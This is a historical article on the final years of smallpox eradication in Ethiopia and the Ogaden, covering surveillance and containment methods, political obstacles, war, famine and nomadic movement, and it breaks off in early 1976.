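# The end of smallpox in Ethiopia and Somalia, 1976–1977: eradication amid war and among nomads

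## Smallpox, the eradication campaign and the Horn of Africa

Smallpox was a contagious human disease caused by the variola virus. Its severe form killed a fifth or more of the unvaccinated people it infected. In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox, which meant permanently ending its natural transmission everywhere. The disease last spread naturally in the Horn of Africa, in Ethiopia until August 1976 and in Somalia until 26 October 1977, the date of the world's last natural case. During this period Ethiopia faced a revolution and several armed revolts, and in 1977 Somalia invaded it. Many of the people the vaccinators had to reach were herders who crossed the border with their animals, following the rains.

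### How the disease spread

The virus spread from person to person, nearly always at close quarters. An infected person felt well for 10 to 14 days, usually 12. *The Clinical Features of Smallpox*, the opening chapter of the WHO's history of the campaign, gives a full range of 7 to 19 days. Fever then began suddenly, with headache and often backache. A rash appeared two or three days later and turned to pustules and then to scabs.

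People with smallpox were not contagious during the incubation period, according to the US National Academies' *Overview of Smallpox and Its Surveillance and Control*. They infected others mainly once the rash appeared, when sores in the mouth and throat broke open and shed virus into the saliva. Nishiura and Eichner (2006), in *Infectiousness of smallpox relative to disease age*, used records of who had infected whom and found that patients passed the virus on most often between the third and sixth days after the fever began. Including the incubation period, the gap between one case and the next it caused was typically a little over two weeks.

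Survivors were immune for life and did not remain carriers, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the WHO history. To persist, the virus therefore had to infect a new susceptible person every two or three weeks. If it did not, the chain of infection ended, and the disease could return only from outside.

Eradication depended on smallpox having no animal host. WHO staff investigated this because an animal reservoir had already defeated an attempt to eradicate yellow fever. In 1967 Isao Arita of the WHO surveyed 26 institutions that handled large numbers of monkeys and apes. He learned of five unpublished outbreaks of monkeypox, a related virus, among the animals, but no human cases. Human cases of monkeypox were found in Africa from 1970 and looked just like smallpox, but field surveys that ran until 1986 showed that the infection could not sustain itself from person to person. Another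 worry was that the smallpox virus might lie dormant. Dutch researchers had found live virus in scabs after 13 years in a laboratory. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* records that in field conditions the virus stayed infectious for no more than days or weeks unless someone deliberately put it into the skin.

### Why the mild form was harder to end

Variola major, the severe form of smallpox, killed 5 to 25 per cent of patients in an outbreak, and occasionally more, according to the WHO history. The CDC's *Clinical Signs and Symptoms of Smallpox* puts the death rate at about 30 per cent for unvaccinated patients. Variola minor killed about 1 per cent or fewer. Doctors could not tell the two forms apart in a single patient, so they judged by the outbreak. If no more than one of about 50 patients died, it was usually variola minor.

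Variola minor was the only form of smallpox that eradication staff found in Ethiopia after their programme began in 1971, and it was also the form in Somalia. In 1971 the Ethiopian programme recorded 530 deaths among 26,329 cases. This fatality rate, about 2 per cent, is higher than usual for variola minor, but the teams may have missed many of the mildest cases, which would inflate the rate.

Variola minor was mild, which made it harder to find and contain than variola major, whose severity had helped to expose cases and keep patients in one place. Ethiopian patients with variola minor had so few symptoms, even at the height of the illness, that they travelled easily and infected people on the way, according to *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, the chapter of the WHO history on those countries. In Somalia, some health staff reserved the name "true smallpox" for severe cases and called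 the rest "alastrim", so mild cases often never entered the smallpox figures. Some groups of herders also hid their sick, because other groups had traditionally shunned anyone with variola major and still did. *Somalia and Djibouti*, the next chapter of the same history, describes both practices.

Governments also had less reason to act. Ethiopia had many worse health problems. It refused for nearly three years even to discuss a programme, then gave the one it got only limited support until 1975. The WHO likewise ranked variola major in Asia above variola minor in Africa, and directed its discretionary money to India and Bangladesh.

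### Vaccination, scars and variolation

Vaccinators put live vaccinia virus, a relative of variola, into the skin, where it normally causes only a local sore. If the vaccination "takes", the sore heals to a scar. Protection was strong for five years but was sometimes gone after more than twenty. The campaign relied on freeze-dried vaccine, which kept its strength in the heat, unlike older liquid vaccine. It also relied on the bifurcated needle, a simple two-pronged instrument that vaccinators used to prick a tiny amount of vaccine into the skin.

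A tally of doses could be badly misleading. In 1966 Somalia vaccinated 194,000 people with vaccine of doubtful quality, and a study the next year found that only 14 per cent of first vaccinations had taken. Inspectors therefore checked people's arms for vaccination scars instead of relying on dose records. When US Peace Corps volunteers surveyed rural Somalia in 1968, they found scars on 2 per cent of children under five. Scars were imperfect evidence, because a rough instrument or a bacterial infection could leave one without any immunity, and the jet injector, a device that fires vaccine through the skin, sometimes left a mark too small to notice. They were still a better index of immunity than health workers had for most other infectious diseases. Pockmarks also gave evidence of past outbreaks. In Yemen, surveyors in 1978 and 1979 found 2,514 people with the facial scars of smallpox, none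 younger than 11.

Variolation, a practice older than vaccination, involves putting pus or scabs from a smallpox patient into the skin of a healthy person, who usually has a mild illness and is afterwards immune. Unlike vaccine, the material contains the smallpox virus itself, so the recipient can give others ordinary smallpox. In Ethiopia the head of a household generally variolated his own family once cases had appeared nearby. Many Amhara, the main population of the central highlands, preferred variolation and religious ceremonies to vaccination. Programme staff attributed more than 3,000 of the cases of 1971, or 12 per cent, to variolation, counting only people who developed a general rash. Somali herders had largely given up the practice by the 1970s, though Ethiopian staff saw one Somali-speaking group in the desert still using it in August 1976.

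### Surveillance and containment

The first plan for most countries was to vaccinate nearly everyone. Field studies in Pakistan between 1965 and 1968 suggested a more efficient approach. Researchers found that cases clustered even in heavily infected districts, that the virus spread more slowly than most people believed, and that only a few chains of infection sustained it through the low season. Staff could break those chains if they could find them. Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, dates the change of strategy in West Africa to 1968.

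The method has two halves, a search for cases and then the isolation of patients and vaccination of the people around them. A two-person team in Ethiopia in the early 1970s went about it like this:

1. The leader drew a sketch map, since printed maps were incomplete and often wrong, and planned a tour of the district. A single tour could mean three or four weeks on foot.
2. The team called on officials, then went to markets, schools, clinics and churches, held up a WHO card for recognising smallpox, and asked whether anyone had seen the disease.
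3. They walked to the place of each reported case. If it was smallpox, they filled in a form for the household with the name, age, sex, past smallpox and vaccination of every member. Good investigators also asked where the patient had caught it, because the answer could lead to another outbreak.
4. They vaccinated the people living nearby and moved on.

The search half worked well with few people. In June 1972 James Siemon, a surveillance officer, and one vaccinator spent 14 days in a remote mountain district of 275,000 people that had reported no smallpox for six months. No official, village leader or health worker knew of any cases, but five people at three markets and two schools did. All five described the same outbreak of eight cases in three households, between two and nine hours' walk away. Follow-up surveys confirmed that there were no other outbreaks in the district.

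Containment was the weaker half of the strategy, because Ethiopia had too few staff for a team to stay at an outbreak, isolate the patient, and vaccinate visitors and people who had been away. Some outbreaks continued for weeks after the vaccinators left, or spread to other villages. The mildness of the disease also made containment harder. The National Academies explain that isolating patients and vaccinating their close contacts mattered more against smallpox than general immunity in the population, because infectious patients were typically in bed. This reasoning is sound for variola major, but applies much less to a patient with mild disease who feels well enough to drive cattle to market.

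### The Intensified Programme, 1967 to 1975

When the WHO's Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme began in 1967, smallpox was endemic in 31 countries or territories, meaning it kept spreading there without new cases from outside. They lay in four separate zones: Brazil, Indonesia, sub-Saharan Africa, and a belt of southern Asia from Afghanistan to what is now Bangladesh. Governments reported 131,776 cases that year, but staff came to think that perhaps one case in a hundred was reported.

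By the end of 1970, West and Central Africa were free of smallpox except for Zaire. Brazil, and with it the Americas, followed in April 1971 and Indonesia in January 1972. Reported cases worldwide fell to 33,693 in 1970 but rose to 135,904 in 1973, the highest total for 15 years, although smallpox was endemic in only six countries at the start of that year. Some of the rise came from real epidemics in South Asia and some from better searching, so staff increasingly measured progress by the number of outbreaks. In Asia in 1974, an outbreak meant a village or part of a town with a case in the preceding four weeks. Near the end in India and Bangladesh, staff extended this period to six weeks from the last known case, because families sometimes hid a patient who could have infected others. India had its last case in May 1975 and Bangladesh had its last on 16 October, which ended variola major.

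At the end of 1975 Ethiopia was the only endemic country the WHO knew of, with 66 known outbreaks, all of variola minor, according to *A Chronology of Progress, 1967-1980*, the year-by-year summary in the WHO history. Smallpox had not died out by itself in Ethiopia's thinly populated districts, as it generally had elsewhere in Africa once the towns and the accessible countryside were clear. Somalia was counted as free of smallpox. It reported between 5 and 14 cases a year from 1972 to 1975 and described nearly all of them as importations from Ethiopia. The WHO had limited means of checking such reports. It followed up rumours, but it could not publish a case without the government's approval, and Iran and Iraq had both concealed epidemics only a few years earlier.

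### Highlands, desert and herders

Ethiopia had about 25.5 million people in 1970, most of them in the central highlands at 1,500 to 3,000 metres. Houses there stood a few hundred metres to a kilometre apart, among mountains and deep ravines. More than half the population lived over a day's walk from any road, and from June to September rain made large areas inaccessible. Ethiopians spoke some 70 languages and dialects, so a vaccinator might have to ask a question through a chain of two or three interpreters.

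The land falls away to scrub desert in the east and south. The most important part of this desert for the eradication campaign was the Ogaden, in south-eastern Ethiopia. Its people were mainly Somali-speaking herders, and Somalia claimed the territory. Its borders with Somalia and the French Territory of the Afars and the Issas (Djibouti from 1977) were open and unmarked. Somalia had 3.1 million people in 1975, about half of them nomads, with 3.5 million camels, 4.5 million cattle and 15 million sheep and goats.

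The nomads' movements depended on water. In the north, herders spent the dry season around deep wells, mostly inside Somalia, and moved south to a grassy plateau in Ethiopia when the rains came between March and June. Movements in the south were less regular. During the rains, groups from west of the Juba river went further west, some of them into Kenya, while those between the Juba and the Shabelle scattered away from the rivers to escape tsetse flies and other insects. Rain might fall on only a few square kilometres, so each group sent out scouts. If their report was good, the whole camp could pack its huts on to camels and move 50 kilometres or more over several days. A group often consisted of just three or four families, and it split up or exchanged members easily. Women, girls and small children stayed with the camp, while the young men took the camels much further. A vaccinator who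 learned where a group was camped might find that it had left by the next day.

People also moved outside the seasonal pattern. Some herders took seasonal work on banana and sugar plantations in southern Somalia. The drought of 1974 and 1975 drove an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people out of the Ethiopian Ogaden, many of them into relief camps in Somalia and the French territory.

Emperor Haile Selassie ruled Ethiopia until 1974 through appointed governors, many of them his relatives, and through landlords who often ignored the governors. The revolutionary government that deposed him that year abolished feudal land tenure. Most areas welcomed this, but some resisted by force. Meanwhile, an older revolt in the northern province of Eritrea grew worse. In Somalia, officers who took power in a 1969 coup governed through a Supreme Revolutionary Council and wanted to unite all Somalis in one state,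 including those in the Ogaden. The Western Somalia Liberation Front, a guerrilla movement with Somali support, fought Ethiopian rule there from about 1974. Somalia's government had a working administration in every region, while Ethiopia's had none in parts of the highlands and much of the Ogaden.

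## Ethiopia's late start, 1967 to 1974

Ethiopia was the last of the countries with endemic smallpox in 1967 to begin a programme against the disease, in January 1971. WHO staff had wanted to start there much sooner because they thought that the Sudan, Somalia and the French territory were already free of smallpox and that infected travellers from Ethiopia could easily bring it back. The main obstacle to an earlier start was another eradication programme.

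### The malaria programme's opposition

Ethiopia was trying to eradicate malaria with 8,000 workers and more than US$8 million a year, most of it from foreign donors. Government officials assumed that a smallpox programme would cost as much, and the foreign malaria advisers encouraged this belief. From 1967 the WHO repeatedly asked to send staff to Addis Ababa, the capital, to discuss the options. The refusals puzzled WHO staff, since most governments would at least talk. According to *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, it gradually emerged that the American adviser to the malaria programme and his Ethiopian counterpart had advised the Minister of Health not to receive the WHO staff. They had told him that a smallpox campaign would fatally compromise their own, which was making little progress.

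Malaria programme officials were wrong about the cost of fighting smallpox. Between 1969 and 1979 the WHO, the Ethiopian government and other donors together spent about $16 million on smallpox in Ethiopia, roughly what the malaria programme spent in two years. The officials had more reason to worry about their workers, because the WHO hoped that malaria staff, who already went from house to house, would look for smallpox and vaccinate people on their rounds.

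The mildness of the disease probably mattered less at this stage. In its history of volunteers' work against smallpox, the Peace Corps, the US government's volunteer agency, gives mildness as a reason for Ethiopia's initial reluctance. But a health officer had reported an outbreak with many deaths as late as 1964, and staff learned only in 1971 that the country had no severe smallpox. Mildness better explains why the government gave the programme so little once it had started.

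WHO staff tried to bypass the minister. They talked to Ethiopian officials and American malaria advisers in Geneva and to aid officials in Washington, without result. They also briefed George Lythcott, an adviser to the American-aided smallpox programme in West and Central Africa. He was due to speak at a meeting in Addis Ababa, where he could have raised the matter informally, but US officials cancelled his trip just before he was to leave and gave no explanation.

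The deadlock ended largely by accident. In October 1969, while the minister and his secretary were abroad, a subordinate accepted the latest WHO request. Donald Henderson, who directed the WHO's smallpox programme, flew in at once with Ehsan Shafa, its regional adviser. The minister was displeased to find them there when he returned, but he gave them two weeks to draft a plan. They consulted, among others, Kurt Weithaler, an Austrian doctor who ran the Imperial Guard's hospital and was a friend of Emperor Haile Selassie. The minister received the plan on a Saturday, with a decision due on the Monday, and showed little interest. Without telling the WHO team, Weithaler took it to the Emperor, who ordered the minister to support it.

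The Emperor's order brought permission but few resources. Ethiopia paid its own staff and provided offices, while the WHO and foreign governments paid for nearly everything else. The malaria programme still would not help. It had a large reserve of vehicles parked south of the capital. When the smallpox staff asked to borrow some, the vehicles disappeared and the staff were told that all were in use. They later learned that the vehicles were in a motor pool in a remote part of the desert.

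### What the first teams found

Weithaler became the programme's chief, and Ciro de Quadros, an epidemiologist who had worked in Brazil's smallpox campaign, took charge of surveillance. According to *Experiences with smallpox eradication in Ethiopia* (2011), no other country had used surveillance and containment from the first day of its programme. The programme planned mass vaccination only for the few towns. The staff hoped to stop transmission wherever they could travel, after which the disease might die out by itself in at least some more remote areas.

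For the first six months the programme had 39 people in the field: two WHO advisers, 21 Ethiopian health officers and sanitarians (public health workers with broad training), and 16 Peace Corps volunteers. They shared six Land Rovers. Most went to four provinces in the south-west, near the Sudan, where people generally accepted vaccination. Two teams covered the capital and the province around it. Every other province got one sanitarian, who travelled by bus or mule.

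Nobody knew how much smallpox the teams would find. Ethiopia had reported 722 cases in 1970, and many health workers had told Henderson and Shafa in 1969 that they had seen few cases recently, or none for years. The teams found 278 cases in the last two weeks of January, 1,493 in February and 3,434 in March, by which time Ethiopia accounted for half the cases reported worldwide. Vincent Radke, a volunteer in Kefa province, heard of so many infected villages in the first classroom he visited that he skipped the others and went straight out to investigate. In the worst areas, he and his colleagues soon gave up on vaccinating village by village. They looked for the outer edge of the epidemic and vaccinated people there to stop it from spreading further.

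Henderson did not believe the numbers at first. He cabled a warning against recording rumours as cases, and Weithaler and de Quadros replied indignantly that they counted only cases their staff had confirmed individually. Their figures were therefore a minimum. By the end of June the 39 workers had documented 13,447 cases, more than India had recorded in the whole of 1970. An Ethiopian cattle herder had also carried the disease into Kenya, where health workers found an outbreak of 46 cases in March. The scale of the epidemic and concern in neighbouring countries alarmed the Ethiopian government, which began to give the programme somewhat more help but still refused to transfer any malaria staff.

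From June the rains kept the teams close to the main roads. They vaccinated 154,000 people in Addis Ababa in two months, with the help of secondary-school students. Elsewhere in the world smallpox spread less easily in the wet season and often died out over large areas, so the staff hoped to return to a smaller epidemic. Instead they found 2,113 cases in September and 3,322 in December. Over the year they performed 3.1 million vaccinations, enough for at most about an eighth of the population.

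### How two people could search a district

By the end of 1972 the programme had 82 staff and 49 vehicles, and radios from Japan linked the provinces. Most provinces had two search teams, each responsible for 500,000 to two million people. A team had only two members because local leaders could easily feed and house two visitors, and an evening with a leader often brought help with the next day's search. In the mountains a Land Rover was useful mainly for dropping the team at the end of a road and collecting it two to four weeks later.

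In the oral history *David Bourne* (Global Health Chronicles, 2008), a former Peace Corps volunteer describes such tours in the highland provinces of Gojam and Welo. He would fly to a district town, walk about 80 kilometres from dawn until dark the next day, and then go from village to village for a month. In his second year he had a guide but no interpreter. His hosts shared what food they had, although they sometimes argued within his hearing about who would have to take him in, unaware that he understood.

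District officials rarely knew of any smallpox, because they had little contact with villagers. The team called on them mainly for letters of introduction. Markets were much more useful for finding cases. Most people at a weekly market lived within three hours' walk, but some had travelled for three days, so a few conversations could cover a large area. Villages held their markets on different days, and the team had to plan its route around them. Sunday services at the highland churches drew adults from up to 15 kilometres away. According to the Peace Corps, another volunteer, Robert Steinglass, timed his work near the pilgrimage site of Lalibela to the Orthodox calendar. He followed up every report from pilgrims, though many led him on long walks to people who had some other illness.

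James Siemon's search in June 1972 tested this method where smallpox seemed to be absent. His district covered 48,000 square kilometres, more than Denmark, and had one health centre, four health stations and eight schools. Only five people, at markets and schools, knew of any cases, and all five described the same outbreak. If the district had had several other outbreaks of that size, some of the people questioned would probably have mentioned one.

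Siemon traced the outbreak to smallpox imported from another province. *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen* counts eight cases. The Peace Corps counts nine and attributes at least seven of them to variolation. If so, the villagers caused most of the outbreak while trying to protect their families. The test covered a single district, where the team could travel freely. The method could not work where fighting kept searchers out, and although it found outbreaks, it did nothing to make people accept vaccination.

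### Negotiating access in Eritrea

In Eritrea, the northern province in revolt, fighting periodically cut road access to large areas, and the government could not enter others at all. The programme had one sanitarian there, Tadesse Fissehaye. He contacted every health unit, set up a reporting network and encouraged the staff to vaccinate their patients and people nearby. Being Eritrean helped him reach the dissident groups, and he explained the programme to them and won their cooperation. After that he could usually travel throughout the province to investigate outbreaks.

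He contained 65 outbreaks with 487 cases in 1971, and ten with 86 cases in 1972. Eritrea had its last endemic case in December 1972. Two importations the next year caused only three cases.

Besides his agreements with the rebels, he was helped by Eritrea's roads and health centres, which outnumbered those of any other province. Neighbouring Tigray was more mountainous and had fewer resources, but war had not closed its roads. There another lone sanitarian, Worku Gebre Selassie, won the personal support of a respected governor, who got civil and health authorities throughout the province to join the search. Tigray also ended transmission by the end of 1972. In both provinces one capable worker succeeded after gaining the consent of whoever controlled the territory, whether the government or its opponents. The timing was fortunate, because the fighting in the north later became much worse and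 travel much harder.

### Resistance in the highlands

The number of cases fell every year, but unevenly, as the figures in *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen* show.

| Zone | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (Eritrea, Tigray) | 1,751 | 760 | 20 | 30 |
| Central (Gojam, Gonder, Welo) | 4,872 | 5,745 | 2,409 | 3,125 |
| South-west | 13,019 | 4,767 | 317 | 73 |
| Shewa (around Addis Ababa) | 1,884 | 1,065 | 1,034 | 320 |
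| South-east (including the Ogaden) | 4,803 | 4,662 | 1,634 | 891 |
| **Ethiopia** | **26,329** | **16,999** | **5,414** | **4,439** |

Searching improved over these years, so cases probably fell more steeply than the totals did. In the south-west, where most of the staff had started, cases almost disappeared. The central provinces' share of the country's cases rose from less than a fifth in 1971 to 70 per cent in 1974.

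The difference was partly due to how people received the vaccinators. In much of the south, people wanted vaccination so much that some villages invented outbreaks to bring a team, and others left notes along the trails asking for a visit. But among some groups in the south-west, people bit the staff. In the central highlands, many Amhara refused vaccination even when officials, village chiefs and priests urged them to accept it. According to the Peace Corps, other priests told villagers to chase the teams away, and people there saw smallpox as a punishment from God.

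Bourne met a more practical objection. The adults who made the decisions had often had smallpox and knew they could not catch it again. Their illness had been mild, and they worried more about other diseases. Most let him vaccinate their children, but he had to go and find them.

Staff tried a different approach in almost every village. Some people would accept vaccine only on the wrist, the usual place for variolation, some only from a jet injector, and some only after receiving other medicines. Vaccinating half of an infected village could take weeks of persuasion. In Welo during the famine of 1973 and 1974, Steinglass offered grain to people who agreed to vaccination. He and his Ethiopian colleagues vaccinated 1,000 people a day, and he estimated that they would have managed about 20 without the grain. Some health workers used soldiers instead. Scott Porterfield, a volunteer who opposed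 this, saw a soldier break a man's foot with a rifle.

When a village threw him out, Bourne vaccinated the villages around it. The ring of immune neighbours made it harder for the virus to leave the village or to return later, but did nothing to stop an outbreak already spreading inside. Global Health Chronicles records that Bourne thought the ring also protected the people who had refused, though it did so only partly. By the end of 1973 the programme had given enough vaccinations for a third of Ethiopia's population, but for only a fifth of the people in the central provinces.

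### Famine and help from the neighbours

In the middle of 1973 the staff had good reason to be optimistic. They found only 71 cases in September, and outside the central provinces the infected areas were few and scattered. They invited health officials from Kenya, the Sudan and the French territory to Addis Ababa to plan for what might be the last smallpox season.

Drought and famine struck the east and north-east that autumn and killed an estimated 200,000 people. Herders moved into the highlands, and people left infected parts of Welo for other provinces. They took smallpox into areas that had been free of it, and across the borders into Somalia and the French territory. Staff found 542 cases in November and 508 in December, almost as many as in the same months of 1972.

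Ethiopia could not deal with outbreaks among nomads and refugees across its eastern desert. Early in 1974, with Ethiopia's approval, the French territory sent five teams with 46 people, 20 vehicles and three helicopters. They searched and vaccinated for six weeks, up to 300 kilometres inside Ethiopia, while Ethiopian staff supplied petrol and coordinated the work by radio. Kenyan teams began a continuing programme in the districts along the Kenyan border.

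The Sudan sent 12 people in three Land Rovers into western Gojam, led by a sanitarian, Abdul Gadir El Sid. They took two months to cover about 250 kilometres, over tracks that no vehicle had used for years. They built bridges, cut a path with knives and burned undergrowth, and nearly lost a vehicle in the fire. They had brought blankets to sell for the Ethiopian money they needed on the second half of the journey. They vaccinated some 20,000 people and found no smallpox. This finding was useful because the rest of the province was among the worst infected places in the country, and the Ethiopian programme had nobody to spare for the western third of Gojam.

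The neighbours were also protecting themselves, since all three had received smallpox from Ethiopia. The Sudan was free of the disease in 1967, but importations that year and the next led to several years of endemic transmission. Staff from the malaria programme finally joined the smallpox work too in 1974, after several of them had caught smallpox.

### Revolution and the first helicopters

Working conditions in the central provinces worsened during 1974. Because of fighting, the army closed sub-districts and sometimes whole districts to the teams, and elsewhere the teams needed an armed escort. Some foreign volunteers left. Ethiopian health officers took over their work with the help of students, whose university had closed because of the unrest. In September the revolution removed the Emperor whose order had started the programme. Bourne returned to one district town after a gun battle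 over a judge whom residents accused of taking people's property. No guide would go north with him the next day, and he left on the plane that had brought the judge's armed relatives.

In 1973 the programme appealed for helicopters to reach the mountain areas, but neither foreign donors nor the Ethiopian army responded. In June 1974 the US Surgeon General found $220,000 in his domestic health budget to lease two. The Peace Corps dates his commitment to May 1973, which is hard to reconcile with the unanswered appeals later that year. Petrus Koswara, the WHO adviser who was planning the helicopter search in Welo, died of a heart attack at 43 after weeks of exhausting field work.

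The search began in mid-November 1974. Helicopters set teams down in remote areas, and each team then worked on foot and by mule towards a pick-up point seven to ten days away. Each flying hour cost about $250. At highland altitudes the helicopters could lift only three passengers. They also had a short range, so trucks had to take drums of fuel from Addis Ababa to depots near the search areas. Where villagers refused vaccination, the pilots flew in officials to talk to them. Refusals were fewer than before in many areas, and staff attributed this partly to the spectacle of the helicopters arriving. But de Quadros recalled that in one village a priest threw a live hand grenade at a helicopter to defend his people against "heretics".

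The helicopter teams found fewer outbreaks than the staff had expected. In Gonder they eliminated a focus that had produced 60 per cent of the cases in the area. In Gojam, smallpox seemed to be confined to 24 of the province's 1,800 parishes. Transmission continued in southern Welo, but by the end of the year it had stopped in eight of the country's 14 provinces.

Most of the money and the best staff went to the highlands throughout this period. In the south-east, teams had contained the outbreaks in the populous north of Hararge province by mid-1974, but smallpox kept spreading among the herders in the desert. Most of the staff expected it to die out largely by itself among so few people, and until March 1976 they ran only a modest and poorly organised programme in the Ogaden.

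## Ending transmission in Ethiopia during civil war, 1975 to August 1976

On 23 July 1975 the programme's staff knew of 131 active outbreaks in Ethiopia, meaning places where someone had fallen ill with smallpox in the previous six weeks. They lay in 13 clusters covering 15,360 square kilometres, little more than 1 per cent of the country. Gojam had 79 of the outbreaks, Shewa 24 and Gonder 15. Hararge and Bale, the two south-eastern provinces that included most of the Ogaden, together had only seven.

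These figures, from *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, were a rough guide at best. The staff had taken the six-week rule from Asia, and it was hard to apply in Ethiopia. They could take a place off the list only after an epidemiologist had gone back six weeks after the last case. Many of the outbreaks in Gojam, Shewa and Gonder were in areas that fighting had forced the teams to leave, so these outbreaks stayed on the list whether or not anyone there was still infected. New outbreaks in the same areas could go unnoticed. The low figure for the Ogaden was probably due in large part to poor searching.

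### New staff and money

Early in 1975 the staff feared losing the progress they had made. They still numbered fewer than 100, the closed areas were growing, and the WHO was sending its spare money to Bangladesh, where famine and refugees had set off major epidemics. By the summer it was reasonably certain that smallpox was ending in Asia, so the WHO could move experienced people and money to Ethiopia.

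Henderson met Ethiopian and WHO staff in July to plan an intensified programme that would run to the end of 1976. The plan called for 85 Ethiopian surveillance officers, 16 WHO advisers, up to 1,200 temporary field workers, and four helicopters instead of two. The revolutionary government agreed to declare the programme a matter of the highest priority, and in October it provided a larger headquarters with a vehicle repair shop. At the end of the year Yemane Tekeste, an Ethiopian health officer, became director, and Weithaler stayed on as senior WHO adviser.

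De Quadros later called this the best phase of the programme. The Pan American Health Organization's *Immunization Newsletter* (2014) reprints his recollection that all other United Nations operations in Ethiopia stopped after the revolution. The smallpox programme continued and was, in his word, "nationalised", hiring senior Ethiopians in every province and recruiting many more people locally. He remembered five helicopters, one more than the plan allowed.

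The government was sending 60,000 students into the villages to teach people to read, and it let some of them work with the smallpox teams. These students were working in their home areas, so they knew who could persuade a village to accept vaccination. They partly made up for the loss of foreign volunteers. The remaining Austrians and Americans had left after some embassies decided that the countryside was too dangerous, though the Japanese volunteers stayed.

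Fuel was another problem. Trucks brought petrol to Addis Ababa from the coast in armed convoys until June 1975, when the destruction of a major road bridge cut the route. The capital had rationing, and many other places had no petrol. John Phillips, the acting head of the United Nations Development Programme's office in Ethiopia, arranged with the French government and an oil company to bring petrol by rail from Djibouti. Trucks and a chartered aircraft then took it to the provinces. The helicopters could keep flying because Addis Ababa happened to have a large stock of aviation fuel, which the government released to the programme.

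The plan also depended on money that the WHO did not yet have. In July 1975 its staff estimated that the smallpox programme as a whole would need $1.56 million in 1976 beyond the WHO's regular budget, and they had $345,000. In a memorandum on 17 February 1976, Henderson warned the WHO's regional director that money for Ethiopia would run out in April or May. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the WHO history, quotes his complaint that he would have expected "all sorts of support at this time". In May the United States gave $3 million, which paid for many more local workers. The US Public Health Service also provided nearly $2 million for helicopters between 1974 and 1977. According to the same chapter, smallpox staff had to appeal personally, and often repeatedly, for every contribution, even when success was close.

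### The Blue Nile gorge

The programme kept sending its most able people to the highlands. By the end of 1975 they had stopped transmission in Shewa and Welo and had found no cases in Gonder since July. The main problem was Gojam, where four adjoining sub-districts in and beside the Blue Nile gorge were heavily infected and closed to the teams.

The gorge forms Gojam's southern border and is one of the widest and deepest ravines in the world. Crossing it took at least two days. Its many inhabitants were hostile to strangers, so teams often needed an armed escort when they could enter. For much of 1974 and 1975, teams could not enter.

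They worked around the rim instead, looking for cases and vaccinating people in the adjoining areas, much as Bourne had done around villages that threw him out. Smallpox in Ethiopia seldom travelled far. Of the 4,565 outbreaks whose source the staff traced between 1971 and 1976, 87 per cent came from the same sub-district and only about one in 20 from another district. A belt of immune people around the gorge should therefore have stopped most of the infection coming out. But many people on the rim refused vaccination, and infected people repeatedly carried the disease beyond the rim.

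The staff had trouble even learning whether a village in the gorge had smallpox. They once heard rumours of it in a village whose people they believed had killed members of a German expedition on the Blue Nile. A schoolboy from the area, who had relatives in the village and so a reason to visit, volunteered to find out. While playing with the children there, he obtained scabs from a child who had had a rash, and a laboratory confirmed smallpox. The errand was dangerous for a boy, and the teams could not yet do anything about the disease there.

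Early in 1976 the programme hired armed civil guards to accompany teams through the infected part of Gojam. The province had its last case at the end of March.

Smallpox had continued to spread undetected in Gonder during the six months without a reported case. Fighting had closed a district in the gorge for nearly a year, and when it died down in January 1976, search teams found that smallpox had been spreading there all along. The district lay near the infected part of Gojam, but its epidemic was a separate chain of infection. The staff used civil guards again and stopped the outbreaks only with difficulty.

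As the search widened, staff found another focus 120 kilometres to the north, with 24 outbreaks and 140 cases. A travelling musician had brought the virus there from the gorge in December 1975. People there accepted vaccination, which made containment easier. Staff found and contained the last outbreak in the central highlands on 29 June, and the last highland patient fell ill on 5 July.

Active outbreaks at the end of each month in 1976 were as follows.

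| Province | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | June | July | Aug | Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gojam | 15 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gonder | 11 | 18 | 15 | 16 | 33 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Hararge | 14 | 19 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bale | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ethiopia** | **42** | **52** | **27** | **27** | **43** | **35** | **10** | **5** | **0** |

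Better searching at least partly explains Gonder's peak in May. By the end of August, nobody in the highlands had fallen ill with smallpox for eight weeks, so the one outbreak in Gonder was probably still listed because an epidemiologist had not yet visited.

It is hard to say how much the armed guards achieved. They got teams into infected places that had been closed, and the last cases followed within months. But the fighting did not ease enough for teams to travel widely through the gorge until 1977, and even then they went with guards. By that time the virus had gone, although few people there had been vaccinated. In some villages it must have died out without the programme's help. Nobody was there to find out why, but perhaps most of the people who could catch it had already done so, or vaccination in neighbouring areas had stopped it from coming back.

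### False confidence in the Ogaden

Smallpox had spread slowly among herders, from the north-western highlands into the Ogaden desert. The first reports from staff there were reassuring. Staff guessed that the affected population was no more than 300,000, with a third living along a river that vehicles could easily reach. They had vaccinated people in the river settlements, refugees at food shelters, herders at water-holes, and anyone else they met on their searches. The WHO epidemiologist estimated that at least 60 per cent of the population was protected. This seemed to confirm the general belief that smallpox would soon die out in the desert.

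The estimate was wrong partly because the population was much larger than the staff thought, so they had vaccinated a smaller share of it. They had also worked mostly where people were easy to find, so they learned little about herders who kept away from the river and the shelters. Once a better programme began, its staff found that immunity was far lower than the records indicated.

At a meeting in August 1975, the director of Somalia's smallpox programme made similar claims, telling the Ethiopian staff that 85 per cent of Somalia's nomads had been vaccinated and that surveillance there was very thorough. It later became clear that both sides had greatly overestimated their work.

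In late February 1976, Henderson found a well-organised operation under de Quadros in Gojam, Gonder and Welo. In northern Hararge, however, inexperienced workers had reported five outbreaks of chickenpox as smallpox. Conditions were worse in the Ogaden. At a watering place 20 kilometres from the Somali border, the hut for isolating smallpox patients stood unguarded in the middle of a herders' camp, and people from the camp, many of them unvaccinated, often visited it. At another camp, the doctor had called patients out of isolation to examine them in his office, where they infected two other people.

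In these two camps, the staff had found the patients, which was usually the difficult part in a desert, but had then exposed new people to infection.

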